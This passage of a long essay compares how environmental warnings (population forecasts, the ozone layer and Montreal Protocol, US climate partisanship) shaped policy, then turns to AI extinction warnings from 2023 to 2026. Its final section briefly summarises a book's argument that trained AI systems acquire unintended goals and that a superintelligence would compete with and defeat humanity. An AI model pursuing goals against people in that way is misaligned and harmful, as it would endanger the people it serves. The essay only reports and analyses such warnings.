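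*The Limits to Growth* may be linked to China's one-child policy. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown that in 1978 Song Jian, a missile scientist, met European researchers working in the Club of Rome's tradition, then returned to China and made his own population projections, which helped to justify the policy in 1980. But Chinese leaders were already determined to limit births, and fertility had more than halved during the 1970s.

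### What the failed forecasts cost

Critics often assert that failed predictions, including Ehrlich's, have destroyed environmentalists' credibility. A tribute to him in PNAS in November 2026 drew furious responses. On a website sceptical of climate science, Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, complained that he had never said "I was wrong." Ehrlich and his wife Anne had written in 2009 that the most serious flaw in *The Population Bomb* was perhaps that it was too optimistic. The conservative site Townhall also criticised the tribute, in Bolt (2026), *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*. Demsas, who writes for a liberal magazine, shares the anger, so it is not confined to opponents of environmental regulation.

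These articles show that people remember a failed forecast after 58 years, but they do not measure whether anyone trusts environmentalists less because of it. In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions that gave a date for environmental catastrophe, and 48 of those dates had already passed. They argued that such predictions undermine trust, but they did not measure whether people had stopped listening either.

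A general collapse of trust should be visible in the available figures for the United States, and it isn't. Ehrlich's last deadline passed in the early 1980s, just as the Sierra Club, which had helped to publish his book, was growing fast, and Dunlap and Scarce found that public support rose over the same decade. Support might have risen further without Ehrlich, and opposition to James Watt, Reagan's interior secretary, led many people to join environmental groups.

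The damage is easier to find among politicians and on the subject of population. In 1983 Reagan said in a speech in South Carolina that there were no such things as limits to growth. The next year his administration told a United Nations conference in Mexico City that population growth was in itself a "neutral phenomenon", an argument close to Simon's. It also cut funds to foreign groups that promoted abortion, and later withheld money from the UN's population fund because of coercion in China. Opposition to abortion and disgust at forced operations probably explain more of this than the failed forecasts do.

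Scientists' reluctance to discuss population also has several causes. In *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?*, the historian Naomi Oreskes recalls that for years she left it out of her talks on climate change because the main cause of warming was fossil fuel emissions, not the number of people.

A date makes a forecast easier to ridicule, and people who forecast when AI will become dangerous run the same risk. But a date also lets others check the forecast. Demsas gives Ehrlich credit for being so specific. If Ehrlich had not named the decade, his critics could not have shown that he was wrong.

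## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974, six years after *The Population Bomb*, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, predicted in *Nature* that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy part of the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Their forecast of global harm turned out to be largely right. Nobody could see the destruction happening, and most of the damage lay decades ahead, yet in 1987 governments agreed to binding limits on the gases in the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined. The protocol is the best precedent for the hope that a warning about an unseen danger can produce law.

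### How a spray can destroys ozone

The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). A General Motors team had developed them around 1930 as a safe coolant, since they neither burn nor poison people. Manufacturers later used them to propel hairspray and deodorant, to make foam and to clean electronics. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift upwards:

1. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule.
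2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The new molecule meets a loose oxygen atom and breaks up: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
4. The chlorine atom is free again and can attack more ozone.

One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a stable compound. Molina and Rowland soon estimated that if industry kept releasing CFCs at the same rate, the world would eventually lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone. Rowland told his wife that the work was going well but looked like the end of the world.

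### The spray can boycott

The public message was narrower than that. Newspapers and campaigners said that the gas from spray cans would thin the ozone layer, let through more ultraviolet light and give more people skin cancer. Readers could follow each step, much as Carson's readers had followed DDT from leaf to worm to robin. The extra cancers were not quite a proximate harm, because they were still a prediction. But everybody knew what skin cancer was, and people could do without spray cans.

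Americans responded by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to a comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto agreements by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They could easily switch, since shops also sold roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. In June 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, which annoyed the rest of the industry.

The manufacturers resisted. Chemical Week quoted the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, calling the theory "a science fiction tale". The aerosol industry sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British professor who dismissed the warnings as a scare. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, DuPont also promised, to its later regret, to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

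The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported Molina and Rowland in 1976, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Europeans had access to the same science but were much less alarmed. The European Community capped its capacity to make CFCs and cut their use in aerosols by only 30 per cent. This is some evidence that public alarm contributed to the stricter US rules, though European governments were also closer to their chemical companies.

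The ban then made the problem seem solved. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioners, foam and electronics, and by the mid-1980s world production was back to about its 1974 level. The academy's estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes by then, because they would cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody had a reason to buy them. Alarm had led to the removal of CFCs from one type of product, mainly in one country, and then faded, as Downs would have expected.

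### The hole over Antarctica

In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s, a drop that no model had predicted. If the ozone overhead were pure gas at ground-level pressure, it would once have formed a layer about 3 millimetres deep, but by 1984 the layer would have been less than 2 millimetres deep.

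The explanation had been missing the effects of the Antarctic winter. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, says that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent, and that clouds form in that air. Chlorine reacts on the cloud particles and can then destroy ozone quickly once the sun returns in spring.

The word "hole" helped people understand the ozone problem. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar has argued that they grasped it more easily than climate change because they could picture rays coming through a damaged shield. The picture was slightly wrong, since the "hole" is an area of thin ozone, but it led people to the correct conclusion.

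The hole's influence on the treaty is less clear. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that delegates deliberately set the hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. The strongest evidence came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and scientists announced the results two weeks after the signing. Still, the delegates and the people they answered to had all seen the satellite pictures, and it is hard to believe that the pictures had no effect.

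Opponents of a strong treaty inside the Reagan administration damaged their own case. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred "personal protection", meaning hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. Environmentalists and cartoonists asked how he would get sunglasses onto fish and cattle. Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA and approved a position calling for deep cuts. People have often suggested that having a skin cancer removed from his nose in 1985 influenced him, but nobody has shown that it did.

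Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, and Reagan called it "a monumental achievement". Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist, is often named alongside him, but her government was among those resisting deep cuts in 1987, and Britain had a large CFC producer, ICI. She changed course in 1988, hosted an international ozone conference in London in 1989, and in 1990 opened the meeting that agreed to end CFC production. In 1995, after their party had begun to turn against environmental regulation, some Republicans in Congress tried and failed to undo the American phase-out.

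### DuPont changes its mind

DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. In September 1986 it told its customers that it favoured an international limit on CFCs, though not yet their abolition. In February 1988 three senators reminded the company of its promise from 1975, and on 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists, including one of DuPont's own, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the populated northern latitudes since 1969. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

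James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in a 1997 study of DuPont's strategy, explain the change mainly by profit. CFCs were a cheap commodity with low margins, and DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop patented replacements, but these would sell only if the law removed CFCs from the market. American producers had also already lost their aerosol business at home, while European firms had kept theirs. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, was pushing the EPA towards further rules that would apply only in the United States, whereas a treaty would bind foreign producers too.

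Profit explains DuPont's position in 1986 well, but it explains the company's change of position in March 1988 less well. DuPont's commercial prospects hardly changed between the 4th and the 24th of that month, while the scientific evidence did. DuPont was probably able to accept the science because it had something else to sell. If so, the boycott of the 1970s contributed indirectly, by leading to the American ban that made a worldwide rule attractive to American firms.

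### How the protocol works

The protocol set limits on a weighted total of CFCs, and not on each gas separately:

> a country's total = tonnes of each gas × the gas's power to destroy ozone, added together

CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has a weight of 1, and CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, has a weight of 0.8. A country therefore got the same credit for giving up 100 tonnes of the refrigerant as for giving up 125 tonnes of the solvent, so it could start with whichever was cheaper to replace.

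Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries outside it, and later could not sell to them either. The treaty also provided for bans on importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), considers these penalties essential. Any one country might prefer to let others give up CFCs, but once most of the world's buyers have joined, a country outside the treaty loses more in trade than it saves by keeping them. The protocol could take effect only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the early members knew that the market outside would be small.

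Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India, which expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, did not think this was enough and stayed out. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay the additional cost of switching, and both countries joined within about two years.

The members can also vote to speed up the timetable for any gas already on the list, and the vote binds them all without ratification by each parliament. Adding a new gas still requires ratification. The power to speed up the timetable mattered a great deal because the original cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up.

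| Agreement | Main requirement for richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 |

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The Secretariat also reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier rounds.

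### The recovery so far

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

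The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a misleading sign of how the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

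The treaty exempts gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that very little escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) calculates that leaks at the present rate could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. Cheating has been easier to deal with than this exemption. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

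### What the success depended on

Economists often point to the protocol's costs and benefits. EPA figures from 1988, which Sunstein and Barrett both use, put the cost to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. If the United States had acted alone, the benefit would still have been nearly $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. These estimates run to 2165 and depend on guesses about how much CFC use would have grown, so the exact figures are unreliable. But even if the estimated benefit of acting alone was ten times too high, the real benefit was more than six times the cost, so the United States would have had a reason to act whatever other countries did.

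The estimates explain American support better than they explain anyone else's. India had less to gain, partly because dark skin gives some protection against skin cancer, and more to lose if refrigerators became expensive. The fund and the trade penalties better explain why such countries joined.

The availability of substitutes only partly explains the treaty's success, though people often give it as the reason. Replacements for CFCs in spray cans existed in 1974. For refrigerators and electronics, companies had promising compounds but few finished products when governments signed, and the political scientist Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the protocol set off the rapid search for alternatives. Some turned out to be cheaper than CFCs. The Canadian company Nortel spent about $1 million changing how it cleaned circuit boards and saved about $4 million. Unlike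 Pinchot, whose timber forecast had failed because he ignored substitution, the ozone negotiators relied on it, and they set a first target that countries could largely meet with methods they already had.

Public alarm mattered most at the start, when it led to the American aerosol ban and gave the United States a reason to want other countries to follow. The alarm did not last the full thirteen years, and it did not need to. After 1978 the work passed largely to scientists, officials, lawyers and a handful of companies, who went further than they had planned because measurements showed real ozone loss. The small number of companies made agreement much easier. Five firms made all of America's CFCs, and the largest could afford to stop because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and its customers would still need refrigerants.

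## Climate change and the split between the American parties

The governments that limited CFCs in 1987 soon turned to carbon dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas and warms the climate by trapping heat. They planned to proceed as they had with ozone, signing a general convention first and agreeing on limits later. At the time, the issue was not associated with either American party. Reagan's administration helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises the science for governments. George H. W. Bush, running to succeed him in 1988, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

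Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

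### How the gap opened

The longest record of this partisan split comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans since the 1970s whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on the environment. The sociologists Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap analysed the answers from 1974 to 2012. AI Impacts, a group that mostly studies the future of AI, draws on their work in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*. In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to answer "too little". Support for more spending then rose in both parties, and in 1990 more than 70 per cent of each gave that answer. Over the next two decades support hardly changed among Democrats but fell steeply among Republicans. In a 2023 poll reported by Fortune (2023), 51 per cent of Republicans and 6 per cent of Democrats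 said the government spent too much.

Gallup's polls on global warming show the same thing happening later. The table combines figures from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) with 2026 figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Percentage who agree (Democrats / Republicans) | 1997 | 2008 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
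| The effects of global warming have already begun | 52 / 48 | 76 / 42 | 75 / 41 | 82 / 28 |
| The news exaggerates how serious it is | 27 / 37 | 17 / 59 | 12 / 59 | 3 / 71 |
| It will seriously threaten me or my way of life | 31 / 20 | 49 / 26 | 56 / 23 | 68 / 12 |

Each poll reached about a thousand people, so the figure for one party could be wrong by several points, but errors of that size cannot explain a gap that grew from 4 points to 54.

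Democrats and Republicans grew further apart on many issues in these years, but on climate change more than most. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. As AI Impacts reads the results, the partisan gap in concern about the environment was as wide as the gap on illegal immigration and wider than the gap on every other issue. The gap on global warming alone was twice as wide as the gap on the environment.

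Most other rich countries have no comparable split between left and right over climate change. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 of them whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce its effects. Left and right gave much the same answers in Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The gap in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country. French and South Korean politics are about as bitter as American politics, so bitterness alone does not produce a split over climate. Britain is now a weaker example because its Conservative Party promised in 2025 to repeal the country's main climate law.

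### From Rio to An Inconvenient Truth

In June 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. At Bush's insistence, the treaty set no binding limits. The Senate approved it that October without recording how anyone voted, as it often does when nobody doubts the result.

The election campaign that autumn was less friendly. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for vice president, had held hearings on climate research in the 1980s and had just published *Earth in the Balance*, in which he argued that rescuing the environment should be the "central organizing principle for civilization". Bush called him "Ozone Man" and said his policies would leave Americans "up to our neck in owls" and out of work. He was referring to the northern spotted owl, whose protection had stopped much of the logging in the Pacific Northwest.

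After Bill Clinton and Gore won, they proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It was poorly designed for reducing carbon dioxide emissions. Coal releases almost twice as much carbon dioxide as natural gas for the same amount of energy, but both would have been taxed at the same basic rate. Nuclear and hydroelectric power, which release hardly any, would also have been taxed, while wind and solar power were exempt. One industry after another asked for an exemption, and each success encouraged others to try. The House passed the tax in May 1993 by 219 votes to 213, with every Republican voting against it. The Senate would not accept it, and Congress settled for 4.3 cents on a gallon of petrol.

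House Democrats had therefore voted for an unpopular tax that never took effect. In 1994 they lost their majority for the first time in forty years, though a ban on assault weapons and Newt Gingrich's unusually national campaign also hurt them.

The next defeat came from both parties. In July 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate limits in Kyoto, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that the United States should not sign any treaty that bound rich countries but not poor ones, or that would seriously harm the economy. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, was one of its two main sponsors. Gore flew to Kyoto that December to rescue the talks, and the resulting protocol set limits for the United States but none for China or India. Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

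The campaign for the treaty seems to have divided the public more than the vote did. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues polled Americans before and after the debate over Kyoto. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. After Gallup's next survey, Big Think commented that the film's picture of a looming crisis had stirred Democrats but had hardly reached most Republicans. The polls fit this only loosely. The share of Democrats who told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming rose from 35 per cent in 2004 to 51 per cent in March 2006, two months before the film opened, and to 58 per cent a year later. The share of Republicans who did also rose that year, from 19 to 24 per cent. It did not fall to 11 per cent until 2010,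 after Barack Obama had become president and the economy had collapsed.

### Heninger's explanation

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that different choices could have kept climate change bipartisan, and has drawn advice for AI campaigners from this history. *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarises his argument that climate scientists and environmentalists allied themselves with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still willing to listen. In his account, Democrats then proposed badly designed measures, chiefly the energy tax and the Kyoto treaty, and these two mistakes gave fossil fuel companies the chance to win over the Republican Party.

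Heninger is persuasive about the badly designed measures, but his claim that environmentalists neglected Republicans is harder to establish. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* finds almost no evidence in his report that environmentalists ignored receptive Republicans, and criticizes him for seeming to expect them to have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". There is also some evidence against the claim. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had fought DDT in the courts, worked with Bush's White House on a system of tradable permits to reduce acid rain. The system became part of the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which passed by 401 votes to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate.

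The review suggests instead that the conflict was unavoidable. Environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were each powerful enough to capture a party, and they came into conflict in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed measures that would have cost the companies a lot of money. Pew's survey gives this some support. Six of the seven places without a split produce little or no coal, oil or gas, and Britain is the exception. The same explanation accounts for the difference from ozone, because DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, whereas an oil company had little to sell but fuel.

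Heninger also tested whether taking sides had at least helped environmentalists to pass laws. He combined the laws in a 2013 Congressional Research Service summary of the main laws that the EPA administers with those in a Library of Congress guide to significant environmental laws. He then added the major amendments that Wikipedia lists for each law and any important forerunners he found, and grouped them all by four-year presidential term from 1945 onwards. Clearly more laws were passed in the terms from the 1960s to the 1980s than in those before or after.

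The decline is real, but partisanship is only one possible reason for it. Congress has passed fewer laws on every subject since the 1980s. It also had less need for new environmental laws once it had passed basic ones such as the Clean Air Act, though counting amendments partly allows for that. Lists built around the EPA also miss the largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which worked mainly through the tax code. Some bipartisan laws still passed, and in 2016 the House voted 403 to 12 to rewrite the main law on toxic chemicals.

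### The countermovement and the sorting of voters

Dunlap, McCright and their colleagues put most of the blame on a countermovement, meaning organisations formed to oppose a movement, often with industry money. This one included fossil fuel companies, business associations, conservative think tanks and their donors, friendly media and a few contrarian scientists. Coal, oil and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before closing in the early 2000s. The think tanks mostly argued that the science was uncertain and that action would damage the economy. After Republicans took over Congress in 1995, their committees invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists to testify, and newspapers began to quote both sides as though scientists were evenly divided.

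The dates are a problem for the simplest version of this account. The first sceptical publication from a major conservative think tank appeared in 1991, and such publications became common only in 1996 and 1997. By then Republican support for environmental spending had been falling for several years. Mother Jones' *When Did Republicans Start Hating the Environment?* describes an answer from McCright and colleagues, who argue that when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, conservatives replaced the "Red Scare" with a "Green Scare" and began to treat environmentalism as another route to socialism. On this view, the hostility began with disputes over land, owls and the Rio summit, and the campaign of climate scepticism built on it.

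Mother Jones also raises a rival explanation, party sorting. Over these decades conservatives moved into the Republican Party and liberals into the Democratic Party, so the Republicans surveyed in 1996 were not the same sort of people as those surveyed in 1974. Part of the gap may therefore come from people who changed parties but kept their opinions. The Society Pages treats the survey series as evidence for sorting. But sorting can hardly be the whole explanation, since it would have affected most issues and the environmental gap grew unusually large.

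Voters also take cues from politicians, especially voters who follow politics closely. Dunlap and colleagues compared people with and without college degrees between 2009 and 2016. Among Democrats, 64 per cent of those without a degree and 81 per cent of those with one thought the effects of warming had begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 35 and 36 per cent. If Republicans had doubted this simply because they lacked information, those with degrees should have been closer to the scientists' view.

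One kind of cue may be the party of the president. In *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*, Sorensen reports on a study by the sociologists Erik Johnson and Philip Schwadel, who used surveys of more than 20,000 people from 1973 to 2014. They found that support for environmental spending fell under Carter, Clinton and Obama, mainly among Republicans, who expected a Democratic president to go too far, and recovered under Reagan and the first Bush. This fits the rise in the share of Republicans who told Gallup that the news exaggerated global warming, from 59 per cent in 2008 to 72 per cent in 2010, after Obama took office. But the pattern no longer seems to hold for climate change. The gap between the parties grew quickly under George W. Bush, and in March 2026, with Donald Trump in office, only 6 per cent of Republicans worried a great deal about global warming,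 the lowest figure Gallup has recorded.

These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Companies with a lot to lose funded the opposition. The energy tax and the Kyoto treaty gave them easy targets, and voters followed their parties. Heninger's claim that environmentalists could have prevented the split by courting Republicans is the least certain, because nobody knows how long a friendly Republican could have resisted the companies' money and the primary voters. In 2008 the party's presidential candidate, John McCain, supported limits on carbon dioxide, and Gingrich filmed an advertisement for climate action with the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi. Three years later Gingrich called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

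### Did alarm cause the split?

Alarm about the climate was common before the parties divided. In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the world was really warming. The next year Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, warned the United Nations of "irretrievable damage to the atmosphere, to the oceans, to earth itself". In 1990 Republicans and Democrats still gave similar answers about environmental spending. The share of Republicans who thought the danger was exaggerated then rose from 37 per cent in 1997 to 59 per cent in 2004, so *An Inconvenient Truth*, released in 2006, did not start the rise.

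The crisis frame may still have contributed indirectly. An earlier study of conservative think tanks, quoted in Mother Jones, argued that the urgency of the Rio summit alarmed conservative leaders. An emergency seemed to justify taxes, regulation and international control, all of which they opposed. Republicans understood early on that the wording mattered. In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised them to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming", and to keep stressing scientific uncertainty.

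The strongest language about climate change came after the American parties had split. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group, began blocking roads in 2018, and school strikes spread around the world. In May 2019 the Guardian told its writers to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" to "climate change", and the British Parliament, under a Conservative government, declared an emergency without a vote. If such language were enough to divide parties, Britain should have split at least as badly as the United States, but two years later Pew found no significant gap in Britain.

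Emergency language may have widened an existing gap between the parties. Between 2016 and 2026 the share of Republicans who blamed global warming mainly on human activity fell from 43 to 28 per cent, while the Democratic share rose from 84 to 90 per cent. But Trump, who called climate change a hoax, dominated the Republican Party over the same ten years, and the polls do not measure his influence separately from that of the activists. Calmer wording probably would not have closed the gap by then. Dunlap and colleagues found only one experiment that tested favourable messages alongside denial, as people meet them in real life. In that experiment, messages about jobs or national security had no effect on belief in climate change, and the denial reduced it.

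The subject of a warning seems to matter more than its tone. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 38 per cent of Republicans worried a great deal about polluted drinking water, according to the Miami Herald (2026), more than six times the share who worried as much about the climate. Dirty water is an immediate, local harm, and neither party has made it its own issue, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains more of the difference.

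### The cliff edge at 1.5°C

Campaigners also needed a number. The Paris Agreement of 2015 committed governments to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2018 the IPCC reported that staying within 1.5°C would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions to about 45 per cent below their 2010 level by 2030. Many headline writers turned this into "12 years to save the planet".

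*Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, describes how the 1.5°C target gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to imagine it as a cliff edge. Scientists describe many separate thresholds at different temperatures, some of which would take a decade to play out and some thousands of years. Then 2024 became the first calendar year above 1.5°C, earlier than most people expected. A single year does not break the Paris goal, which concerns the average over decades, but campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, and they changed their message to "every fraction of a degree matters".

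This resembles the trouble with *The Limits to Growth*, whose readers remembered the dates and forgot the conditions. But the IPCC's forecast was sound, and the confusion arose because people treated a political target as a physical boundary. That confusion probably discourages supporters. In Pew's 2026 survey, 69 per cent of Democrats thought that countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up 18 points in four years. Trump's reversals explain this rise at least as well as the missed target does, and Democrats have not stopped worrying. Since 2017 an average of 69 per cent have told Gallup that they worry a great deal, compared with 49 per cent between 2009 and 2016.

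### How long one party's gains have lasted

American climate policy has changed with almost every new president. Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. In January 2026 Trump also announced that the country would withdraw from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved without a roll-call vote.

Laws have been only a little safer than agreements. The Inflation Reduction Act gave large tax credits for wind and solar power, electric cars and efficient buildings. No Republican voted for it. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 under a budget procedure that prevents the minority from blocking a bill. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to repeal most of the credits, and won by the same margin. Jacoby, Ward and Richels (2026) note in *What Election Result for the Climate?* that support for energy storage, nuclear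 and hydroelectric power survived. The subsidies had lasted less than three years, although the factories and solar farms they helped pay for are still there.

The other main policy was regulation. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate a pollutant from cars once its administrator judges that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Act*, 2026). Obama's EPA made that judgment about six greenhouse gases in 2009, and Trump's EPA revoked it on 12 February 2026. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) calls the judgment the bedrock of federal climate policy. In March, 24 states and a dozen or so cities and counties sued, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The courts had not ruled by 19 November, when Jones (2026) reviewed the case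 in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, along with a separate challenge to the partial repeal of carbon limits on power plants.

The 1970 act's near-unanimous passage did not protect the climate rules, because Congress had never voted to use the act against carbon dioxide. The agency had to infer its authority from this general law and a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, and another administration could read the law differently.

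Republicans have supported one significant climate measure in recent years, the reduction of HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs. In December 2020 Trump signed a law to phase them down, and in 2022 the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans voting for it. American manufacturers wanted both the law and the amendment because they had replacements to sell, as DuPont had in 1988.

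Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Shah 2026, *What Experts Think the Democratic Blue Wave Will Mean For Climate Action*). *What Comes First for Climate in the New Congress?* (Alice Hill and Ellison 2026) describes how many candidates in close races played down the climate and talked about the cost of living, a tactic known as "climate hushing". When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats plan to promote clean energy as a way to lower household bills, according to PBS News' *Democrats plan to challenge Trump's fossil fuel agenda and push clean energy* (2026). Trump has promised to use his veto aggressively. Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act with votes from both parties. Abrahams (2026), in *What Do the Results of the Midterm Elections Mean for Clean Energy*, expects the federal rollbacks to stand.

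## Warnings of extinction in AI politics, 2023 to 2026

The answers to the four questions are provisional here, because the public argument about catastrophic AI risk is less than four years old and reached a mass audience only in September 2026. The American parties took about two decades to divide over climate change. Four years after *Silent Spring* was published, the book had been a bestseller and there had been some hearings, but there was still no ban on DDT.

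### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. The letter warned that machines might flood the public with propaganda, take over satisfying jobs and eventually replace people altogether. No developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

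Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. They were making the most advanced AI, and they kept building it after endorsing the most frightening claim about it. Nothing like this happened in the environmental cases. DuPont's chairman, for example, called the ozone theory a science fiction tale.

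In September 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose the goals a system ends up with. A superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would therefore have goals that nobody intended. It would compete with people for the energy and materials they live on, and people would lose. They propose a worldwide ban, enforced by treaty.

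A month later the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The preamble lists concerns, starting with people losing their economic role and ending with extinction. Labour unions, a conservative think tank, Bannon and Ralph Nader backed the institute's later declaration of policy priorities. The declaration's headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Extinction seems to become less prominent as the coalition gets wider.

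### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

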